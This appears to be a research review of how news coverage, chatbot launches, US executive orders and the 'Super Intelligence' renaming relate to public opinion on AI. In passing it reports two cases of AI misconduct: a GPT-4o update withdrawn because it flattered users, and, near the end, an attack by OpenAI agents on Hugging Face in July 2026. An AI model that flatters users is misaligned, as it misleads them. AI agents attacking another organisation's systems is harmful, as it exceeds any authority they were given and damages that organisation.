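The Sentience Institute reports in *Public opinion on AI safety* that the Americans it surveyed also expected more harm from AI in 2023 than in 2021, but their moral concern for AI systems increased too. This is compatible with Jones and Skiena's result, since a person can object to cruelty towards a machine without wanting to give it human rights.

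### Why these comparisons can't show the effect of news

Baumann and colleagues think media coverage probably played a major role in the Swiss change, especially stories about chatbots that invent facts or treat people unfairly. They show that AI's share of Swiss news tripled, but they did not measure whether the coverage was critical or who had seen it. Also, by summer 2023 about 45% of their respondents had tried ChatGPT themselves.

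To see why this matters, suppose that news changed everyone's opinion by the same amount and that trying ChatGPT changed the opinion of the 45% who had done so. The total change in the share of people who reject AI is then:

total change = effect of news + 0.45 × effect of use

The Swiss total was 6.2 percentage points. Very different pairs of effects would produce it:

| Effect of news on everyone | Effect of use on those who tried ChatGPT | Total |
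| --- | --- | --- |
| +6.2 points | None | +6.2 |
| +10 points | −8.4 points | +6.2 |
| None | +13.8 points | +6.2 |

The survey results fit all three rows equally well. In the second row, news lowered opinion of AI by more than the total change, because using AI offset part of the drop. In the third, news had no effect on opinion.

Even this equation leaves out that AI improved between the two surveys and that people's idea of what it is changed. Someone asked about AI that grants loans might have pictured a scoring formula in 2022 but, in 2023, a chatbot that makes things up. Baumann and colleagues gave everyone the same definition of AI, with examples such as face recognition and self-driving cars, but they acknowledge that people may have imagined something else.

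Two surveys also can't show whether opinion was already changing before the first one. If Swiss opinion of AI had been worsening by a few points a year since 2020, the 2022 and 2023 figures could have been the same without any launch.

Posts on social media are even harder to compare over time, because different people start posting about a topic at different times. On Twitter, programmers and mathematicians tended to discuss ChatGPT early and favourably, while people in writing jobs joined later and were more sceptical. The average tweet could therefore become more negative even if nobody changed their mind.

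The Danish researchers got a little closer to the causes by asking who had used ChatGPT. The idea came from a panel of patients, some of whom said that trying it had changed their view of AI. Among people who were unsure about AI in health care in 2022, 29% of those who later tried ChatGPT saw mainly benefits by 2024, compared with 14% of those who hadn't. Opinion became more negative among both users and non-users, but less so among users.

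This still doesn't prove that using ChatGPT improved their opinion. The people who later tried it already viewed AI far more favourably before ChatGPT existed. In 2022, 62% of them saw mainly benefits, compared with 35% of the others. They were also younger and better educated. Comparing only people who gave the same answer in 2022 removes much of the difference between the groups, but doesn't account for how curious they were about technology. The researchers also didn't know what news anyone had read.

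The Danish findings may explain the uneven change in Switzerland. In Denmark, women and people with less education were less likely to have tried ChatGPT. If the same was true in Switzerland, the groups that turned against AI there were the ones with the least experience of it. That would fit the idea that news made everyone warier and using AI offset the effect. Baumann and colleagues don't compare users with non-users, so this remains a guess.

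Dubèl and colleagues measured news exposure more directly by matching Dutch people to the newspapers they read, but could not detect an effect of the coverage's tone on readers' views of ChatGPT. Studying a country where people read about ChatGPT but couldn't easily use it would be another way to separate the effect of news from the effect of use. Italy came close to that during its temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023.

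### What using a chatbot does

An experiment can isolate the effect of one part of a launch. In April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues tested the effect of a first conversation on 220 people (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, 2025). Some chatted briefly with a program based on GPT-3.5, and the others did not.

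The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot and more realistic about its abilities. It also reduced their fear of some familiar uses of AI, such as those in medicine. But it didn't change their fear of more abstract or speculative uses, or their hopes for what AI could do for society.

The experiment was too small to rule out a wider effect from a first chat. If the two groups were the same size, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.38 standard deviations, more than twice the difference Bingaman and colleagues found between their one-sentence frames.

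Longer and more practical use had broader effects. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age British adults in July 2023. Everyone did three tasks that resemble office work. They improved an email about a dispute between colleagues, judged which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The survey took about 28 minutes, and the best performers in each group earned a bonus.

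People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI has more benefits than drawbacks and that people like them will benefit from it. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. They were no more afraid of losing their jobs to it.

Haslberger and colleagues had predicted the opposite when they preregistered the study. They expected that people who saw what ChatGPT can do would worry about their jobs and like AI less. Participants are therefore unlikely to have been trying to give the researchers the answers they wanted.

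The effect on policy views depended on the policy. People who used ChatGPT were less keen on limiting AI but more supportive of government training for workers, and they placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these users expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about others who might not.

All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, which few people did at the time, but most were still beginners. Only 30% used it every week, and 23% had never used it. The results held when the researchers left out the frequent users. A more serious limit is that the tasks suited ChatGPT. A task that involved checking references ChatGPT had invented might have had a different effect.

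These experiments make it less likely that direct use caused the fall in acceptance in Switzerland. The evidence is indirect, though, because Baumann and colleagues asked about parole and medical treatment, and a good experience editing emails with AI may have little effect on opinions about those uses. Regular use also doesn't remove concern. In August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with about half of all Americans.

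### Reading about an advance without using it

A launch also brings news that AI can do something new. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) tested how such news affects trust, using 1,491 American adults from a representative panel in March and April 2024. Half of them read three one-paragraph texts about advances in AI, taken from news and science websites. The rest read about non-AI scientific advances in the same three fields. After each text, participants rated their trust in the advance from 1 to 5.

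| Field | AI text | Other text | Difference in trust, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language from rhythm | −0.75 |
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer in images | An experimental mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | −0.23 |
| Dating | Relationships with chatbots such as Replika | Hormones and the brain in romantic love | −1.22 |

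People trusted the AI advances less than the non-AI advances in all three fields. These differences are large compared with most framing effects in earlier experiments, but they compare trust in two kinds of advances rather than measure the effect of coverage. Nikolova and Angrisani had no group that rated AI without reading anything, so they can't tell whether news of an advance raises or lowers trust in it. For example, reading about Replika may have made people trust it a little more, even though they trusted it far less than other readers trusted a finding about hormones.

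The paired texts also differ in ways other than whether they involve AI. A chatbot that acts as a romantic partner is a product people might object to, while a discovery about the brain requires nothing of them. The two medical texts are the best match because both describe a new way to fight cancer, and the difference in responses was smallest for that pair. If AI itself were the main reason for distrust, that difference should have been closer in size to the others.

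That small average combines different results for men and women. The published coefficients imply that men trusted the two medical advances about equally, while women trusted the AI advance 0.35 standard deviations less than the other. Baumann and colleagues likewise found that Swiss women were more sceptical than men about AI in medical decisions, and the gap grew after ChatGPT's release.

To measure how news of a launch affects opinion, researchers would need to add a group that reads nothing about AI and ask every group the same questions about AI. They could do this in the days after a real launch by having some people read the news, some try the product, some do both and some do neither.

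### Later launches

News coverage of AI and the ways people use it don't always change at the same time. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship began to increase almost as soon as OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. The model's emotional pull did not become a public issue until April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had caused the model to flatter users.

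During those eleven months, people's relationship with the product was changing while there was little news about it. A survey from that period that asked about both AI companions and personal use could help show how use alone affects opinion.

The Reddit posts can't do that, because they show what ChatGPT users choose to write about rather than what the public thinks. The link to GPT-4o is also less certain than it looks. Dai and colleagues assumed that a trend could change only at one of twelve model releases, so they would have attributed a change with another cause to a nearby release.

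The posts also suggest that readers of launch news now have more first-hand experience to compare it with. In January 2023, 61% of the posts asking for help were about how to use ChatGPT. By November 2025, that share had fallen to 26%, and the share complaining that ChatGPT didn't work as expected had risen from 17% to 32%. If first-hand experience weakens the effect of framing, news about a new model should now sway these people less than news about the first one did.

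Daily surveys can track opinion before and after a launch that researchers didn't anticipate. In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2024) has asked 11 American adults a day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI, with results updated through May 2026. The survey was already running when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Support rose until about April 2025 and then fell. Jones's estimate of the turning point is uncertain by about five weeks either way, but even the earliest date in that range is well after DeepSeek's release. The results therefore show no sign of a lasting turn against AI in response to DeepSeek, though straight trend lines would miss a reaction that lasted only a few weeks.

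Jones has answers from 11 people a day, or about 330 in the month before a launch and 330 in the month after. By the formula in the section on methods, that is enough to detect an effect of about 0.22 standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.1, he would need nearly five months of answers on each side. Those months would probably include other launches, since OpenAI alone made twelve major releases in the three years that Dai and colleagues studied, or about one every three months.

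## Do executive orders and other political news shift or divide opinion?

Political messages about AI can shift opinion by a few percentage points, but AI still divides Americans politically much less than climate science does. Presidents have signed several executive orders on AI since 2023, but the polls taken near them can't separate an order's effect from the effect of other news.

### Six orders that could serve as tests

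An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It becomes news on a particular day, so researchers can compare opinion before and after.

| Date | President | What the president ordered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | Joe Biden | Developers of the most powerful AI systems must report safety tests to the government |
| January 2025 | Donald Trump | Agencies must remove barriers to American leadership in AI, including policies based on Biden's order |
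| July 2025 | Trump | Agencies must not buy AI models with a partisan or ideological slant |
| December 2025 | Trump | A new task force must challenge state AI laws in court |
| June 2026 | Trump | Agencies must set up a voluntary framework for government access to top models before release |
| September 2026 | Trump | Agencies must say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" |

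In the December 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump used the economic competition frame, writing that AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" because the country is in a race with its adversaries. Someone who followed the news that week might have learned that state laws were under threat, picked up the idea of a race, or read what critics thought of both. A survey would measure the combined effect of these messages.

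### Interviews just before and just after

The best way to test whether an executive order affects opinion is to use a survey already under way when the president signs it. Researchers compare people who answered in the days before the signing with people who answered in the days after, which political scientists call the "unexpected event during survey" design. If the news didn't affect who answered when, the two groups should be about as similar as if they had been randomly assigned.

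Here is an invented example, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The figures are the percentages who want stricter rules for AI.

| | Before the order | After the order | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 70 | 76 | +6 |
| Republicans | 60 | 56 | −4 |
| Everyone | 65 | 66 | +1 |
| Gap between the parties | 10 | 20 | +10 |

The order barely shifted opinion overall but doubled the gap between the parties, a change that can't be seen from the third row alone.

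The design assumes that early and late respondents are similar. They often differ, because people who answer an online survey on its first day tend to be easier to reach than those who need three reminders. Researchers can reduce the problem by sending invitations in random order throughout the survey period.

It also assumes that nothing else changed opinion in those days. Trump signed the January 2025 order three days after his inauguration, the same week DeepSeek released its R1 model. Biden signed his two days before the UK's AI Safety Summit. A survey conducted before and after either signing would also have measured any reaction to the other event.

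Finally, the news has to be a surprise. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already outlined the administration's approach to "SI" at the United Nations six days before the September 2026 order, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The day after the order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed his own order telling state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". People interviewed later that week could have been reacting to Kratsios or Newsom rather than to the order.

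Detecting a division in opinion takes four times as many survey respondents as detecting a shift of the same size, because researchers have to compare four averages instead of two, each from half as many people. To reliably detect the 10-point change in the example, they would need about 1,400 interviews before the order and 1,400 after.

### What surveys near the orders can show

For *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) surveyed American adults in February 2024 and February 2025, before and after the January 2025 executive order. Overall views of AI scientists did not change significantly. But the surveys were a year apart, with a presidential election in between, so an effect of the order could have faded or been offset by something else.

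Jones's daily survey comes closer to the design because it was running when Trump signed all three of his 2025 orders. It recorded a downturn in spring 2025, too late to match the January order. But its monthly samples are small. If the two parties were equal in size, a month-by-month comparison could reliably detect a change in the gap between them only if that change were at least 0.44 standard deviations, which is larger than most effects of reading an article.

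Polls taken only after an order are less useful for measuring its effect. Nine days after the September 2026 order, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view in an AP-NORC poll. Without results from the same question shortly before the order, nobody can tell whether the order changed that figure.

Prominent warnings about AI are another kind of political news. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which argues that campaigners should talk less about extinction, finds little strong evidence that the 2023 statement on extinction and similar warnings made the public more interested in regulating AI. This is only weak evidence that the warnings had no effect, because interest might have fallen without them.

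### The message and the messenger

An executive order comes from a president whom about half the country opposes, so readers may respond to the person instead of the policy. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment in a representative US survey. To separate these effects, the researchers independently varied what a message said about AI and who delivered it. The messages used three themes from recent coverage: racial bias in automated decisions, automation of jobs, and the social effects of language models. The researchers then measured support for policies to regulate AI.

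Their abstract gives the design but no results, so it doesn't show whether the source matters. In the energy experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, citing a scientist or a news article made little difference, but neither source belonged to a political party.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) tested whether people discount bad news about their own side. Some participants read about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters, and others read about Republican candidates doing so. The study also suggests that support for strict limits isn't confined to the left. Of the 1,477 participants who rated Republicans far more favourably than Democrats, 41% agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately. Some of them had just read about deception, which may have raised the figure.

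### Do liberal and conservative outlets cover AI differently?

*Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere, 2023), a study of more than 7,500 articles, found that liberal American outlets were more negative about AI than conservative ones. Software subtracted each article's share of negative words from its share of positive words and converted the result to a score from 0 to 100, with scores below 50 counted as negative.

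They traced the difference to liberal outlets' greater concern that AI makes social biases worse. Coverage also became more negative after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. The killing had nothing to do with AI, but it drew attention to racial bias and seems to have changed how journalists wrote about the technology.

The difference may not be purely political. Business news is more favourable to AI than other news, so a conservative sample with many *Wall Street Journal* articles would look positive for that reason alone. Concern about bias isn't always more common in liberal outlets either. In the later American data from Allaham and colleagues, right-leaning outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content more often than left-leaning ones.

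Coverage of an order can also depend on who signed it. *Media Bias Alert* (Carroll, 2025), a student's article for AllSides, which rates outlets' political leanings, compares headlines from CNN and Fox News. Fox News reported warnings from state attorneys general that Biden's order "could centralize control over tech", but covered a Trump signing with the headline "Trump declares US will win global AI race". CNN opened its report on Biden's order with the aim of limiting AI's risks while "harnessing its potential", but published an article on Trump's campaign against "woke" AI explaining that the answer "isn't so simple".

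Carroll cites a handful of chosen examples, and not all of them fit. One of the Fox News articles, on "woke" AI, dates from February 2023, eight months before Biden signed the order. The examples show what a partisan difference could look like, but not how common it is.

People who follow different outlets may hold similar views even if the outlets' coverage differs. Walter and colleagues asked people which outlets they used and how they saw AI scientists. In 2025, media use and ideology together explained 7% of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 38% for scientists in general. People who used liberal outlets more were no more negative about AI scientists than other people of similar ideology and media habits. Regular Fox News viewers were very slightly more negative in 2024, but not detectably so in 2025. These results offer little evidence that partisan news was dividing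 audiences, though views of AI scientists aren't the same as views of AI.

### Why hasn't AI become a divisive issue?

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) suggests that political arguments about AI move people towards the middle, which may be why voters don't split over it. The preregistered experiment included 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and ran in October and early November 2024, just before the US election.

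Participants read either a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician or nothing. The optimistic politician promised productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and explained why. They could also choose one of three petitions to sign on Change.org.

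The table shows the difference from the control group in percentage points.

| Answer | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No detectable change |

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign something. The pessimistic statement increased support for intervention but did not make people more willing to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements made them less willing. Only about 3% of participants went on to sign a petition on the website.

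The comparison with the control group has the same weakness as the one in the Georgia State experiment, because only people who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The control group ended up with 3,304 people, compared with 2,650 to 2,773 in the other groups. The 9.3-point gap between readers of the optimistic and pessimistic statements is more reliable, because both groups had to answer such questions.

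Opinions converged because each statement mostly affected people who started on the other side. Pessimists who read the optimistic statement became less keen on intervention, and optimists who read the pessimistic one worried more about jobs. Part of the reason is that someone who would have mentioned job losses anyway can't be persuaded to mention them. But the statements made opinion more polarised among people over 65 and those whose work is highly exposed to AI.

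Battiston and colleagues measured polarisation by how many people chose the optimistic and pessimistic petitions rather than the balanced one, which is different from division between parties. They also found that the statements affected left-wing and right-wing people about equally. But the statements came from an invented politician, so readers had no leader to follow or reject. The same words from Trump might have moved Republicans and Democrats in opposite directions.

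Unlike the framing experiments on AI described earlier, this one included a follow-up. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy views. With roughly 750 people per group, they would very probably have detected the original gap between the optimistic and pessimistic groups if all of it had remained, but they could easily have missed a gap half that size.

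### How far apart are the parties?

Surveys since then have also found small political differences over AI. Walter and colleagues measured them on a five-point scale that combines 13 questions, including whether scientists are trustworthy and whether their work benefits the country.

| Subject | Gap between liberals and conservatives |
| --- | --- |
| Climate science, 2023 | 1.32 |
| Science in general, 2025 | 0.85 |
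| AI science, 2024 | 0.48 |
| AI science, 2025 | 0.28 |

Liberals were more positive about all three. The gap on AI was narrow, but AI scientists scored worse than the others, above all on whether their work avoids unintended consequences (2.33, against 2.85 for scientists in general). In a later survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also concluded that AI was not a polarised issue, although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to act in the public's interest.

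The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a wider gap on regulation. In February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. Most Republicans therefore still wanted more regulation two or three months after Trump's December order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The survey can't show whether that majority had been larger in November, before the order.

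The centre also asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have handled eight issues better. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but it still shows that answers to a question about AI can divide sharply by party when the question names politicians.

*How new issues become polarized* suggests why such splits can come late. It found that state legislators in both parties supported AI policy early on, partly because neither party had yet told its members what to think. By late 2026 politicians were sending clearer signals. Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), while the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI. Surveys from before autumn 2026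 may therefore understate the current division.

### Does it matter what people call AI?

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the name change on 29 September. Under the order, "Super Intelligence" covers exactly the systems that federal law calls artificial intelligence, from chatbots to programs that recommend films. In that sense, the order is an example of equivalency framing, because it gives the same systems a different name.

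The names may not mean the same thing to people. Trump's officials chose the new one to express "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities", which is the social progress frame. But AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, and the word is common in warnings about losing control. Trump hinted at this meaning too when he told reporters, "Sometimes it might be too super," according to Giella.

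Experiments suggest that the term used for a technology can affect how people see it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, compared ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "artificial intelligence". In one experiment, 397 people rated each term on qualities such as how complex, familiar or easy to control it sounded. In another, 622 people read about a system that makes decisions at work, such as whom to hire, and different people saw different terms for it. The choice of term changed how complex people thought the technology was and how much they trusted it. *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a study of 552 people, found that terms also affected anxiety.

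Other studies found little clear effect from wording. In a survey of 2,000 Americans published in 2019, described in GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, people read a statement that AI, robots, or both require careful management. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports that the term made no difference to their answers, but an overwhelming majority agreed with every version, which left little room for an effect. In 2026, Hou and colleagues also found that human-like language made no clear difference to most opinions.

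What an AI system is called probably matters most when readers know nothing else about it. Langer and colleagues point out that participants in many experiments learn almost nothing about a system except its name. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day won't learn much from a new word for it.

People also attach their own meanings to technical terms. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes a 2023 survey that asked when various kinds of AI would exist, without defining the terms. The median answer was two years for "artificial general intelligence" and five for both "human-level" AI and "superintelligence", although experts usually place superintelligence well beyond human level.

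The new name could make later polls harder to interpret. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. If the government's usage spreads, some people will think a question like this is about future machines, and others will think it is about the chatbot on their phone. Measured opposition could then fall even if nobody's views had changed.

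The label "Super Intelligence" has also become a sign of political loyalty, so an experiment would need to test it with and without Trump's name attached. If it alarmed Democrats only when they knew Trump had chosen it, they would be reacting to him rather than to the term.

For now, many people may rarely see the new term "Super Intelligence." "Artificial intelligence" was still the more common Google search in all 50 states, according to a CNN analyst cited in EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026). When the Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" research in science, half of the 12 projects it listed still had "AI" in their names.

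## Has the news made people more negative about AI since 2022?

News coverage has probably contributed to more negative attitudes toward AI since 2022, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause. Americans became much more concerned about AI between 2022 and 2023. Coverage increased steeply over the same period, but its tone seems to have changed only slightly. Since 2023, concern has stayed level overall but risen among young adults.

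### How much has opinion changed?

Comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, as Our World in Data points out. The best American series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report these percentages for "more concerned":

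| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when concern rose in every age group. The total has been flat since then, but concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Over the whole period, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%.

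Pew's wording changed slightly. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that the 2021 question was about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and came with a short definition. If Pew dropped that wording between 2022 and 2023, the change could explain part of the jump. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Baumann and colleagues kept their questions the same in Switzerland and also found people becoming less accepting of AI.

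Other pollsters started later, and their results are less steady. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. It has not risen overall since 2023, but among adults under 30 it rose from 30% to 47%. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose more sharply, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Much of that rise matches a fall in the share with no opinion, from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good fell by only 4 points.

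### What depends on the wording

Roser compared five recent American surveys, all with randomly recruited respondents, and found more negative than positive views in every one. The size of the gap depends heavily on whether people can choose a middle answer:

| Survey in 2026 | Negative | In between | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew: more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup: more harm or more good? | 39% | 52% | 9% |
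| Quinnipiac: more harm or more good in daily life? | 55% | Not offered | 34% |

A campaigner could therefore cite a good survey to say that 9% of Americans view AI positively, or another to say that 34% do. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also asked about concern and excitement separately. It found that 80% were at least somewhat concerned and 35% were at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% must have been both.

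### What should be true if the news is the cause

If news coverage made people more negative about AI, the coverage should have become more negative before public opinion did. The timing of the change in opinion doesn't fit that explanation very well. Paluch found that the tone of American coverage worsened by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year between 2018 and 2024. A steady trend line could hide a sudden drop in 2023, but there is no sign of one in Paluch's results.

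The rise in concern about AI matches the amount of coverage better than its tone. Sanguinetti and Palomo counted five times as many AI headlines in the six months after ChatGPT's launch as in the six months before. More stories of the same average tone could still raise concern if readers give the negative ones more weight. But Pew asks its question only once a year, and researchers would need monthly measures of both coverage and opinion to establish which changed first.

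If news coverage had made people more negative about AI, those who read more news should have changed more. Dubèl and colleagues tested this directly in the Netherlands and could not detect an effect of tone. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that in October 2025, people who paid attention to news about the politics and ethics of new technologies were more supportive of AI research. Enthusiasts may seek out such news, but any negative effect it had was too weak to make people who followed it closely less supportive than others.

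The same national coverage also can't easily explain why people under 30 became more worried about AI after 2023 while people in their fifties became less worried. It could if young adults saw different stories, perhaps on social media, or reacted differently to the same ones.

Finally, if news coverage made people more negative about AI, opinion should have worsened most in the countries with the most negative coverage. North American coverage is more negative than coverage in several other regions, and *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States. But this compares levels of concern, not changes in it, and Rice and Wu's data show that countries already differed widely before ChatGPT existed. Testing the prediction would require comparing how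 far opinion moved in each country with how negative its news became.

### Other explanations

People's own use of AI is unlikely to have made attitudes more negative overall, because use seems to make people like AI more, and it rose over the same period. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. In the Quinnipiac surveys, the share who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in the same year that the share who expected harm rose by 11 points.

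People who don't use AI are also more negative about it. In a March 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of those who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected it to be bad for society, compared with 47% of all adults. People who dislike AI may avoid it, but the British experiment that randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT suggests that using AI also makes people less negative.

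Young adults may be an exception. Most of them use chatbots, and McClain and Park report that they are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as help it. An experiment with half an hour of office tasks may not show what people think of chatbots after two years of using them for homework and job applications.

Worry about jobs fits the change among young adults better. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%, while their general concern rose from 39% to 55%. Among people aged 50 to 64, though, the expectation of job losses rose from 69% to 72% while concern fell from 56% to 47%. People can evidently expect AI to reduce jobs without becoming more worried about it overall, perhaps because they will retire before the losses happen.

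Workers have also become more worried about their own jobs. Quinnipiac found 24% at least somewhat concerned in May 2023 that AI would make their job obsolete, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. This fear could explain the jump in concern about AI between 2022 and 2023 only if it also rose sharply then, and Quinnipiac's figures start too late to check. Some workers may also have picked up the fear from the news.

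Data centres give people a more local reason to object to AI. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed building new ones in their area and 21% supported it. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses. Most of the building boom came after 2023, so this explanation fits the recent rise in negative attitudes better than the initial one. It also doesn't explain the difference between age groups, since higher bills affect older households too.

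Trust in companies rises and falls with opinion of AI, so it is hard to tell whether distrust of technology companies makes people wary of AI or dislike of AI makes them think less of the companies selling it. Gallup found that the share of people who trust businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years, then fell from 31% to 27% in 2026, as more people began to see AI as harmful. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

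Party politics may shape attitudes to AI more than it used to. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If news had reached everyone and affected everyone alike, concern would have risen among conservatives too.

Of the other possible explanations, real incidents are the hardest to separate from news coverage, because almost everyone learns about them from journalists. The same was true of reactor accidents and attitudes to nuclear power. But the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face can't explain any of the trends above, because it happened in July 2026, after Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac had finished their surveys.

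Public opinion could also influence coverage. Editors can see which stories attract readers, so if worried people click on worrying stories, coverage will become more negative after public opinion does. A sudden jump in public concern alongside a slow shift toward negative coverage fits this explanation slightly better than the idea that journalists led the change.

### A rough calculation

The experiments allow a rough estimate of how much repeated exposure could have contributed to the 14-point rise in Pew's survey between 2022 and 2023. If attitudes to AI follow a bell curve, and people answer "more concerned" once they pass a fixed point on it, then a rise in that answer from 38% to 52% means the whole curve moved by 0.36 standard deviations.

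The estimate needs some assumptions about what people read and how they react:

- The average person saw four more AI stories a week in 2023 than in 2022, for example five instead of one.
- Of those stories, 33% were negative and 25% positive, as in Piper and Pearman's North American data, and the rest had no effect.
- A negative story moved a reader's opinion by 0.1 standard deviations, about as much as Bingaman and colleagues' negative sentence seemed to.
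- A positive story moved opinion the other way, either by the same amount or by half as much.

If 33% of stories are negative and 25% are positive, and each shifts readers' attitudes by 0.1 standard deviations in its own direction, the average story makes readers more negative by 0.008 standard deviations. If positive stories have half the effect of negative ones, the figure is 0.0205.

New stories keep adding to the total while the effects of old ones fade, so opinion settles at:

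shift = extra stories per day × average effect per story × average number of days an effect lasts

Coppock's experiments suggest a range for the last term. If 18% of an effect remains after ten days and the effect keeps fading at that rate, it lasts about 6 days on average. If 58% remains, it lasts about 18 days. The op-ed experiment suggests a more extreme possibility, in which half of each effect disappears at once and the other half lasts all year.

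| How effects fade | Equal effects | Negative stories twice as strong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast (18% left after ten days) | +1 point | +3 points |
| Slow (58% left after ten days) | +3 points | +8 points |
| Half lasts all year | +32 points | +59 points |
| Actual rise | +14 points | +14 points |

If effects fade as they ordinarily do, repeated exposure explains between a fourteenth and a little over half of the rise. The results in the third row are far too large, which suggests that lasting effects don't simply add up from story to story. The experiment on repeated climate messages also suggests this, since three messages persuaded people no more than one did.

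These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. If each story had twice the effect, the estimated shifts in the first two rows would roughly double, and the highest estimate would slightly exceed the actual rise. If most people skip stories about AI, the estimates shrink towards zero.

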